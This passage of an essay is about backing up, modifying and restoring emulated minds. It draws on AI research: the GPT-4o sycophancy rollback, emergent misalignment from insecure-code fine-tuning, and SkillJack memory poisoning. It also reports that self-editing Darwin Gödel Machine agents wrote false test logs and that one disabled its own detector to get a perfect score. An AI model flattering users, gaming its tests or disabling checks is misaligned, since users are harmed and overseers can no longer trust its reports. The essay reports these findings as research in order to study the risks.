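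The 1 percent figure is a guess. If nearly every synapse changes slightly every day, the differences would take up about a petabyte a day, and the method would save only half the space. Ignoring very small changes would save more space, but the restored copy would no longer be exact. Storing differences also means that one damaged file can spoil every later version until the next full snapshot.

### How long to keep snapshots

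Suppose the operators modify the pianist on day 0, take a snapshot every day and delete each one after 30 days. Somebody notices the side-effect on day 90. The oldest surviving snapshot dates from day 60, so they all contain the modification. Hourly snapshots would not have helped, because the surviving ones would still all date from after the edit.

The operators can be sure of having a clean snapshot only if they keep each one for at least D + s, where D is the detection delay and s is the time between snapshots. In the example, that is 91 days. Taking snapshots more often reduces how much ordinary life a restoration erases, but the operators must keep snapshots longer to protect against harm that people are slow to notice.

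Nobody knows in advance how long a problem will take to detect, and some modifications may make it take longer. Sotala gives the example of an upload that tries to relieve its stress about friends dying by creating a delusion that they are always alive. The upload may then no longer want to fix itself, so other people would have to notice the problem. If the upload runs fast, they may notice too late. By the time biological friends become suspicious after two months, an upload running at 100 times human speed has lived for about 16 years.

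The safest rule is never to delete a snapshot taken just before a modification merely because it is old. Keeping one for each of 20 modifications would take 40 petabytes of storage, which would cost little compared with running the trials.

Value drift that comes from experience has no such date, so the operators also need a general backup schedule. On the forum LessWrong, a user called Armok proposed hourly backups for undoing recent mistakes and archival ones every few subjective months. If the operators kept the hourly backups for only a day, undoing a fault that took a week to notice could erase months of life. To avoid that gap, they could space the snapshots gradually further apart with age, keeping one between one and two days old, one between two and four, one between four and eight, and so on. Fifteen snapshots would reach back at least 44 years, but the newest one from before a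 fault may be up to four times as old as the fault.

If the operators don't know when a fault began, they can test copies from different dates. They start with a snapshot from the middle of the period, then search the earlier half if the fault is present or the later half if it isn't, and repeat. With 365 daily snapshots, they need to test at most nine dates. This works only if the fault is visible soon after a copy starts. If it takes two years to appear, each copy may have to live for two years.

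### Going back to the old version

Full restoration is the most reliable way to remove a modification, because the January version never had it. But the pianist also loses the sonata and the friendship. Armok noticed the same drawback in using backups to delete an unwanted memory, because every later memory would be lost too.

Restoring the old version doesn't remove causes that lie outside the snapshot. *Undo & selective replay*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on computer systems, distinguishes passing faults from deterministic ones, which recur whenever the same program gets the same input. A deterministic fault will therefore return after a restore and replay unless something changes first. If touring rather than the edit made the pianist careless, the January version will become careless on the same tour too.

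Computer scientists have tried to recover some of what a restoration loses. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* describes an e-mail system whose administrators can return it to an earlier state, repair the fault and then replay everything users did in the meantime. The software tracks any results visible to users that change in the replay, and tries to compensate for the differences. The prototype ran only slightly slower than usual, and one disk could hold days or weeks of the log used for replay.

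The pianist's operators could try the same thing. They would start the unmodified January version and give it the music lessons, books and news of the past two months. At 100 times human speed, this would take about 14 hours, and the pianist might learn the sonata again. But while an e-mail message stays the same when redelivered, a friend's letter answers something the modified pianist said, and the unmodified one might have said something else or been too frightened to go to the party where they met. A replay can therefore recover things learned from books and recordings much better than relationships.

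Replaying a concert might also leave the restored pianist with a memory of playing it in terror, while the audience remembers a calm performance. Leaving such events out of the replay and telling the pianist what happened would probably be kinder and less confusing.

### Reversing only the modification

The meaning of selective reversal isn't obvious even for a single synapse. Suppose the edit halved a synapse's strength from 8 to 4, and learning then raised it to 5. Resetting the synapse to its old value gives 8 and discards the learning. Adding back the 4 that the edit removed gives 9. Doubling the current strength gives 10. The operators can't choose among these results without knowing what the learning was for.

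The more serious difficulty is that the rest of the brain has adapted to the edit. Let w be the brain's synaptic strengths in January, d the edit and L(w + d) the changes that two months of learning made to the edited brain. The brain in March is then

w + d + L(w + d).

Subtracting the edit leaves w + L(w + d). The operators wanted w + L(w), the old brain with the memories it would have formed without the edit. The two are equal only if the edit did not affect what the brain learned.

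As a toy example of how this can go wrong, suppose the pianist plays best with 10 units of arousal. Before the edit, 6 come from its alarm synapses and 4 from deliberate effort. The edit reduces the 6 to 3, and over two months the pianist learns to make up the difference by raising its effort to 7. If the operators then restore only the alarm synapses, the pianist enters a state no earlier version had been in, with 13 units of arousal and worse stage fright than it ever had.

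The pianist might recover, because the learning that raised its effort to 7 could lower it again, much as the body readjusts after someone stops taking a drug. Operators could make this easier by reversing the edit in small steps over several weeks. But a habit that the pianist formed because it felt no alarm may continue after the alarm returns.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. In many programs, undoing an action from six steps ago requires undoing the five later ones first. A program can avoid undoing all five if it records which of them depend on the earlier action. Nobody has such a record for a brain, where many memories may share the same synapses.

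Reversal should be easiest soon after the edit, or when little else has come to depend on the edited part. Removing a calculator that the pianist has used for a day would probably do no harm. Any reversal is a new modification, so the operators should try it on copies first. They can then compare those copies with others started from the January snapshot. If the reversal succeeds, the reversed copies should be as cautious with money as the January ones and still be able to play the new sonata.

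### Merging memories from two versions

The operators could also restore the January version and add the March version's memories to it. Armok thought merging two copies would be "pretty hard", so hard that one shouldn't assume it's possible without explaining how.

The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and surgery that cuts them can leave two minds with separate knowledge. Sotala and Valpola suggest that adding millions of connections between two brains might do the reverse and produce a single mind with access to the memories of both. Current implants are far from able to do this in biological brains. Between two emulations on the same computer, however, adding a connection might be no different from adding one within either brain.

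The connections would not work at once, because each part of the cortex would have to learn what the new signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, when a brain is linked to an artificial extension of the cortex. Two versions of the same pianist might need less time, since most of their synapses are still alike.

If the operators later cut the connections, each mind would keep only what had moved across while they were joined. Some animals sleep with half the brain at a time, and according to Sotala and Valpola, the half that slept doesn't remember what happened until both halves have been awake together. So brains can apparently pass memories from one half to the other, though these halves have been connected all their lives.

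A more direct method would combine the synaptic changes themselves. Sotala and Valpola propose this for a mind with several simultaneous streams of thought that share one memory. For two versions that have lived apart, simple arithmetic can give the wrong result. Suppose both learned the same lesson about money, and each strengthened a synapse by 3 units. Adding the changes gives 6, twice what the lesson required. Averaging gives the correct 3, but it would halve the changes behind everything that only one version had learned, including the sonata.

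Merging could also bring back what the restoration was meant to remove. Sotala and Valpola warn that merged minds may develop entirely new preferences nobody can predict, and that no one knows what kind of merging would keep a mind sane. They consider copying memories without the preferences attached to them, if that proves possible. The March pianist's memory of an expensive holiday may be hard to separate from its feeling that the money didn't matter.

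For now, the most believable and least ambitious method is for the March version to write down what it has learned, or for the operators to start it again when the restored pianist has a question. Armok imagined getting information out of old backups by restarting them in this way. The pianist would know about the friendship without remembering it. It could relearn the sonata from recordings, and at 100 times human speed, 100 hours of practice would take one hour.

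### What stays changed

Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. So before a system releases such an output, it should make sure it can recover the state that produced the output. That way, the bank's computer will still have a record of the payment after a crash.

This precaution doesn't solve the problem for the pianist, because its operators want to get rid of the state that produced its actions. If it spent its savings in February, the restored version won't have the money or remember spending it. Promises raise a similar problem. A concert hall that has sold tickets for the pianist's spring tour will expect a performance, even if the restored version doesn't remember agreeing to one. Sotala and Valpola ask, without answering, whether a merged mind is bound by contracts that either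 original mind signed, and what happens to a contract if a merged mind signs it and then splits.

If an emulation has revealed a secret, restoring an earlier version can make matters worse. If the pianist told its new friend about an old love affair, the friend still knows, but the restored pianist doesn't remember telling them. The operators should at least give it a list of what it has said, signed and paid for. Brown and Patterson note in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that even in a computer system, it is not easy to separate recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones.

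Other people's memories would remain too. In a network of computers, a machine that has received a message from the restored one may have to go back as well, or it will have a record of a message that the restored machine has no record of sending. This can force further machines back, and Elnozahy and colleagues describe how this "domino effect" can return a whole system to its starting point. Computers avoid it by coordinating their snapshots. A community of emulations could do the same, but they seem unlikely to all give up two months of memories so that one pianist who became careless with money can be restored, and the pianist's biological friends could not go back at all.

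The operators can limit the damage by delaying actions that would be hard to reverse. For example, the pianist's contracts might become binding only 90 days after a modification, and larger payments might need a second signature until then. But few people would do business for years with someone whose promises were all provisional.

Restoring the main version also has no effect on copies already running elsewhere. If an agency had licensed 40 copies of the modified pianist in February, then in April all 40 would still ignore warnings about money. The operators would have to find each one and have it restored, which may be impossible if somebody has stolen a copy and hidden it.

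## What happens when artificial neural networks are edited, tested and restored

Companies and researchers already copy trained artificial neural networks, change the copies, test them, release them and reload the old version if the new one turns out badly. The pianist's operators would do roughly the same with an emulation. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots.

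### How far the comparison holds

A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that determine how it continues a text. Training adjusts them, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't automatically change once people start using the model. A snapshot therefore needs little more than the parameters and the software that runs the model. At two bytes each, 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, about a seventy-thousandth of the 2 petabytes estimated earlier for a brain. Restoring the old version also erases no experience, because the model has learned nothing since its release, whereas an emulation would have been learning the whole time.

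Engineers usually change a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters, so engineers seldom pick out one class of connections and weaken it, as someone editing an emulated brain might. Language models also lack hormones and the slow chemistry that might delay a side-effect in a brain. For these reasons, the failure rate of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how often changes to a brain would go wrong.

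In both artificial neural networks and emulated brains, behaviour depends on a vast number of connections that nobody can interpret, so people have to test a changed network to find out what the change did. The comparison is most useful for learning about the procedure: which tests people run, which results they believe, how they discover side effects and what remains after they restore the old version.

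### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, at the time the default model in ChatGPT. The company published two accounts of what happened. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests of the update in some detail.

To prepare an update, OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into a single model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.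 The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their results with those of users on the old one. It passed the safety tests, which mostly concerned harm caused by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

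The one warning came from some of the experts who try out each model by talking to it, who reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly named. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

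Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without altering the model's parameters. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval. The pianist's operators would make the same mistake if they edited it to be more contented and then relied on its report that the edit had gone well.

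The test may also have been too short. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy hearing once that their plan is brilliant but be worse off after hearing it every day for a month.

Detection took only about three days, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so even a side-effect that showed up in one conversation in 10,000 would have reached many people. The emulated pianist has only a few friends and an agent, so the same kind of fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

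Restoring the old version solved the problem with the model, but because the engineers had combined all the changes in one model, it presumably removed the useful ones too. It also couldn't help anyone who had already quit a job or ended a friendship on the model's advice. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, block a release over behavioural problems even when its metrics look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It still expects its tests to miss some problems that appear only in real use.

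### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI had changed several things at once, all related to how the model talks to people. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising side-effect. Training a model on a single narrow task changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws that the user didn't request and isn't told about. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a summary of their January 2026 *Nature* article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model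 gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

Two control sets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced the broad change, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model changed because, without a legitimate request, flawed code is hard to explain except by bad intentions. They found the effect in several models, but how it spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia.

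In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that one of these controls, training on code for educational purposes, was less harmless than it had seemed. They repeated the training with GPT-4.1, a related model, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they placed the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3 percent, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

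They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, much as harmful examples might slip into a company's training data. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the usual questions. But with a system prompt to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

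A set of tests that covers only programming therefore misses the hostile answers on other subjects, and one that covers other subjects in neutral wording may miss answers that appear only when something in the question resembles the training. The pianist's operators could face a similar problem if they reduced its stage fright by training it in one simulated concert hall, because a side-effect might then be strongest backstage. They should test behaviour unrelated to stage fright, and do some of that testing in settings that closely resemble the one used for training.

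### How far further training reversed it

The researchers could have reloaded the original model, which gave no misaligned answers. They tried other remedies because a developer may want to keep whatever else a model has learned.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. By the end, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the system prompt about Python formatting, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 percent, and on two of the eight questions it was substantial. The further training had removed most of the side-effect but made the rest harder to find, because a developer who asked only the usual questions without that prompt would have seen almost no sign of it.

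*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much quicker repair that turned out to depend largely on a difference in length between the safe and risky training answers. The team trained a smaller model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did little harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made them similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. The result shows that an irrelevant difference between two sets of training examples can easily be mistaken for a cure, but it doesn't rule out quick repairs elsewhere, because the team used one model and mainly one set of data.

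The most complete reversal used an aligned model as a teacher. In *distillation*, one network learns to match the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that distillation from an aligned teacher reduced a misaligned model's harmful answers to nearly zero, even when the training text was 800 of the same unsafe examples that had misaligned it. Operators who had kept the old version of an emulation could perhaps use it as a teacher, training the modified version to respond as the old one would in matters of money and leaving its other behavior alone. Nobody knows whether a brain model would learn this without losing other things, including its two months of experience, which had no equivalent in the misaligned models.

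A quicker method leaves the parameters alone and adds a fixed pattern to the network's activity while it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Two versions of the method, using a pattern for honesty taken from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. The model's score on an honesty test, which the fine-tuning had reduced from 56.3 to 46.2 percent, rose to 79.4 and 74.6 percent. The correction raised honesty well past its original level but brought misalignment only about halfway back, so the resulting model matched neither the original nor the damaged one.

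### A program that edits itself

People chose the changes in these experiments, but an emulation might want to modify itself, as Yudkowsky imagined. The nearest existing example is a program that rewrites its own code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical proposal for an AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. They considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. Their system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It can change the code around the language model, such as its editing tools and the order of its steps, but not the model's parameters. It is therefore closer to an emulation that improves its tools and working habits than to one that edits its synapses.

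Each round begins with the selection of an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be chosen, but any agent can be. The chosen agent reads the records of its own failed tasks, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

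After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Much of the improvement remained when the team replaced the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 percent.

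The Polyglot result also gives a small example of how picking the highest scorer favours lucky scores. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The 50 tasks were probably not much easier, since the original agent scored about 14 percent on both sets. Much of the 7-point drop was presumably due to chance, or to improvements that suited those particular tasks.

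Keeping old versions also helped the system improve. When the team made it always build on its latest working version, it improved less, because one bad change made all later progress harder. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. Operators who followed Sotala's suggestion to delete every copy that fails to improve would lose such lines. Storing them takes little space when an agent is a folder of code, but much more when each version is a 2-petabyte emulated mind.

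### Passing the test without doing the task

The program sometimes passed a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, describes cases in which an agent wrote a false log of tests running and passing instead of testing its code. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, so it later treated the untested code as tested.

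The team wrote a function that detected invented tool use by looking for special markers in the agent's records, and set the system to improve its score on this function. Many variants reduced the problem. Others removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this, and one of them got a perfect score because it had disabled the detector, which then found nothing.

The researchers noticed because the archive records every change to the code, and a person can read a deleted line. Operators of an emulation would find a change like this harder to notice. They could compare two snapshots and list millions of altered synapses, but they couldn't tell from the list that one group of changes makes the pianist better at pleasing its examiners. They could restore an earlier version from the archive, but they wouldn't learn from it why they should. It would be safer to keep the tests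 and their records where the modified mind can't edit them.

This will be harder with systems that can alter more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses among agents by estimating how productive their whole line of descendants is. A flaw in the test could therefore shape many generations.

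A test can also fail by accident. *Organon* (2026) describes a self-revising agent with a check meant to catch any new version that was worse than its parent. On a tree-building task, the check never raised an alarm because it counted every legal output as a completed tree. After the agent corrected this, the check found a version that had lost twelve completed trees. The pianist's operators could guard against this kind of failure by running their tests on a copy they had damaged on purpose. If the damaged copy passes, a pass from any other copy is very weak evidence that it is undamaged.

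### Faults that later versions inherit

Suppose the pianist receives six more modifications before anyone notices that an earlier one made it careless with money. Restoring the January version removes all seven. The operators could reapply the six good ones, but they tested those only on a pianist with weakened alarm synapses.

Research on artificial systems offers little help with this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Chen and colleagues as finding the evidence weakest for repairing what later versions inherit. The survey, dated 2 October 2026, draws on 683 papers about the safety of self-evolving agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that save memories, procedures or code from one task and use them in the next. Because they go on learning after a change, they resemble an emulation more closely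 than GPT-4o did. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping bad material out and on stopping harmful actions as they happen, but little evidence on repairing the material's "descendants" or on what happens once a repaired system starts learning again. Few people have tested such repairs, so the shortage of evidence doesn't show that they fail.

SkillJack suggests that deleting false records from an agent's memory can leave serious problems behind. Attackers planted false records, and the agent turned them into a reusable skill. Deleting the original records left the skill in place, and 80.0 percent of the attacks that worked through a skill continued to work.

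Inherited faults are also easy to overlook. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, all 21 configurations of an agent wrote unsafe procedures into their stores. Nineteen later retrieved unsafe procedures, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. Testing only for harm in a fresh session would have missed the other six, which had also stored unsafe procedures. Chen and colleagues point out that a repair is harder to prove than an attack, which needs only one success. To prove a repair, researchers have to check the places where the fault could become active again, let the system learn for a while, and then check again.

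Even reversing a change immediately can be difficult if nobody planned for it. In the preprint *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write improvements to an agent's tools and settings, along with instructions for undoing them. Of 600 attempts, 478 improved the agent, but the undo instructions for 197 of these failed when the team tested them from a range of other starting states. For example, an edit might raise a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. To undo it, the program must have recorded the original 30 seconds, and it also needs instructions for cases where no limit had been set.

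Asking the model to try again with a general description of the error repaired none of the 197 cases. Most of them needed undo commands that the system didn't have, such as one that restores the order of a list. When the team added such commands, the model repaired 142 of the 143 cases that needed them. In another 48, the original commands were enough, and the model repaired 38 once it was told exactly which items had not returned to their old values. These results are encouraging, but the program reversed each change before the agent had learned anything from it, which for the pianist would correspond to undoing the edit before it woke up.

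The SkillJack result also bears on the modest method of saving what a discarded version knew, in which the March pianist writes notes for the restored January one. If the notes include advice about money, the January pianist may learn from them the carelessness the operators went back to remove. The operators could have someone else read the notes first, or start a few copies of the January pianist, give the notes to half of them and compare how the two groups handle a letter from the bank.

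## Who decides whether to go back

By March, the pianist's friends want the operators to restore the January version, but the pianist refuses. It has learned a sonata, made a friend and lost its stage fright, and it thinks its friends worry too much about money. The sonata and the friendship are good reasons to refuse. The opinion about money may be a symptom of the modification, which weakened the alarm that once made the pianist take warnings seriously.

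The upload in Sotala's example, which deluded itself that its friends never die, is in a worse position. He uses the term *wireheading* for a mind modifying itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. The upload wanted its friends to live and now believes they do. If the operators offer to remove the delusion, the upload will think they want to make it falsely believe that its friends are dead.

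An upload with a false belief might accept evidence against it, such as a death certificate, if it still cares about the truth. It is harder to argue an upload out of a changed motive, since a pianist that no longer cares about playing isn't mistaken about any fact. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that people may change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that the new motives may then make them unwilling to reverse the change.

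The operators can't treat every refusal to go back as a sign of damage, though, because someone who has recovered from depression would also refuse. Not every difference between two versions calls for a decision, either. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), the economist Thomas Schelling sets aside ordinary changes of mood. A person can be a warrior by day and a romantic by night without having unstable values, because the two don't conflict. The January and March pianists do conflict, because the January one would have tried to stop the March one from spending its savings. A pianist that wants company one month and solitude the next has only changed mood.

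### Small steps that every version approves

A mind can lose most of its values without making a choice it regrets. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be almost perfectly peaceful. After thinking it over, he might plan to stop at five pills. But by the time he decides about the sixth, the first five have made him care slightly less about pacifism, and keeping 90 percent of his original reluctance now seems good enough. If every version of him is comfortable with one that is 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

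Modifications could add up in the same way. Suppose each one preserves 97 percent of what the previous version valued, and every version accepts the loss of 3 percent. After 50 modifications, the emulation keeps

0.97⁵⁰ = 0.218, or about 22 percent,

of what the first version valued.

| Modifications so far | Kept from the previous version | Kept from the version ten steps earlier | Kept from the first version |
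|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 97% | 74% | 54% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 40% |
| 50 | 97% | 74% | 22% |

The operators would again miss this drift if they compared each version only with its predecessor. If they instead require every version to keep at least 90 percent of the first version's values, they will reject the fourth modification, which would leave 89 percent. Comparing each version with the one ten steps earlier limits how fast the values drift, but not how far. Even if each version must keep 90 percent of the values held ten steps earlier, the emulation may keep only 59 percent of the first version's values after 50 steps.

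The example assumes that someone can count values and that lost ones never return.

Values can also drift without any edits. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation made from a single scan would tend to drift away from the original person unless someone deliberately counteracted it. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion of that post, one participant found this tolerable because people usually endorse the way their values change. Another was sceptical, guessing that 70 percent of the endorsement is a tautology, since people value what they now value, 20 percent is self-justification, and only 10 percent is approval that the earlier self would have shared. If that guess is roughly right, it is a reason to ask the earlier version whether it approves. The same commenter could easily imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of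 drift, which an emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through in a few years.

Operators who compare each version with the first will notice drift, but somebody still has to decide whether it is bad. The first version is a poor standard in one respect, because growth then counts as loss. Most adults have given up much of what they valued at six, and few would let their six-year-old selves veto the change.

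### A promise made beforehand

Gandhi's best option may be to commit himself before he takes the first pill. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is an arbitrary limit, but if he breaks it, he has no other believable limit left. The post describes a similar trick for someone who keeps playing a computer game for ten more minutes after midnight. If the player treats midnight as the only boundary, the alternative to stopping then is to play all night, which is frightening enough to make them stop.

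The pianist could sign an instruction in January to restore its earlier version if it has spent a tenth of its savings by April. This works for harm that somebody foresees. But if anyone had foreseen the carelessness about money, the operators would have tested for it before modifying the main version.

A penalty may also become less effective. Suppose the pianist stakes its collection of old recordings, and a modification makes it care less about music. It will then mind losing the recordings less, just when the threat is needed. The operators could avoid this by restoring the earlier version themselves, without the pianist's cooperation, but then the pianist couldn't get out of a promise that turned out to be foolish.

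Employers could easily abuse a worker's advance consent to being restored. If a worker agrees that its employer may restore an earlier version of it whenever its "performance declines", the employer can erase a month of its life for almost any reason.

### A trial that ends by itself

Bradbury wanted the old state to return automatically unless the mind consciously committed to the new one. This rule would restore a mind too confused to decide, but not the upload with the delusion, which would be able and willing to commit to its new state.

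Somebody else could approve the renewals, but that person would gain power over the mind. If the pianist's agent had to renew the modification every month, the agent could demand that the pianist play at whatever events paid best.

Renewals may also become automatic because going back costs more every month. Suppose that keeping a harmful modification would be as bad for the pianist as losing 20 months of life, and that restoring it costs all the time since the edit. If m months have passed and the probability of harm is p, restoration is the better choice when

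20p > m.

After one month, the operators should restore the pianist if they think harm is more than 5 percent likely. After ten months, they would need to think it more than 50 percent likely, and after 20 months no evidence would be enough. Slow side-effects give little evidence in the first months, when restoring the pianist would erase the least time.

The operators could reduce the loss from going back by letting an unmodified copy carry on the pianist's life in parallel. If they then abandoned the modification, this copy would have its own memories of those two months. The operators would still have to either stop one of the two pianists or let both live.

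### The old version as judge

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later modifications after observing their effects. The operators would start a copy from the January snapshot, show it the March pianist's bank statements and recordings, and let the two talk. The January copy has the values that the pianist had before the edit, and it probably knows the pianist better than any outsider does. The operators can restart it from the snapshot for each new case, so its values won't drift along with those of the version it is judging.

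But the judge has not had the experiences that might justify the change. It has never met the new friend, for example, and may not see why anyone would want to keep the friendship. It also has a strong reason to veto the change if a veto would make it the main version and approval would lead the operators to stop it. The operators should therefore promise it the same future whatever it decides.

The earlier version may be the one with impaired judgement. If the modification relieved a severe depression, for example, the depressed version might conclude that its cheerful successor is deluded.

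Dishonest operators could manipulate this judge more thoroughly than any human judge. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies of a mind would let people find its psychological weaknesses by experiment and then perfect an attack that works on all the copies. The operators might secretly start 1,000 copies of the judge, try a different argument on each, and use the most effective argument at the official hearing. If one argument in 200 works, they will find about five. They could also choose a snapshot from a day when the pianist was unusually agreeable. Somebody other than the operators should therefore keep the judge's snapshot, choose the date it comes from, and record every time anyone starts it.

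### An outside trustee

A friend, a doctor or a court could act as trustee, holding the snapshots and deciding whether to restore one. Unlike a freshly started copy, a trustee would remember earlier cases and could learn from what happened to other emulations.

Prospective users have reason to want a say in this decision. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, and 73 percent at least leaned towards the view that an emulation could be a genuine revival of the person. McKenzie and colleagues also mention the worry that whoever controls the operating system may not have the emulated person's best interests in mind. They add that this might trouble people more if they expect the emulation to be them.

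A trustee may have interests too. The pianist's relatives may prefer the timid January version because it visited them more often, and any trustee could be bribed. Dividing the power makes abuse harder. Suppose five trustees each hold part of a key, and any three of them can order a restoration. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 percent. This figure doesn't hold if the same employer pays all five, because their chances of being corrupt are then no longer independent.

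Human trustees would also be slow. If they deliberate for a week, an emulation running at 100 times human speed lives through almost two years. The operators could pause it until the trustees decide, but then the trustees could keep it paused just by not deciding.

A trustee's duties would need some basis in law. A Gizmodo article raises the possibility that an emulation would count as a non-person with no legal protection, so others could edit it destructively. Sandberg says in the article that even an emulation with rights might be unable to express its wishes. A trustee would then have to judge from the records whether it would want to return to an earlier version.

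Combining these rules could fill some of the gaps each one leaves. Before the modification, the pianist could write down what it would regard as harm. Five trustees could hold the January snapshot and consult a copy of the old version without giving it a veto. If they failed to meet by a fixed date, the operators would pause the pianist and replace the trustees. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest restricting certain kinds of mental modification. Any edit meant to remove the wish to reverse it is an obvious candidate.

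### Starting again from the same state

With regular resets, nobody has to decide when to go back. Shulman proposes that emulations who share a goal could agree to deletion after a limited time, before their experiences change their values. Fresh copies from one saved state would replace them. The operators could examine the saved emulation's motives exhaustively and rely on the results for every copy.

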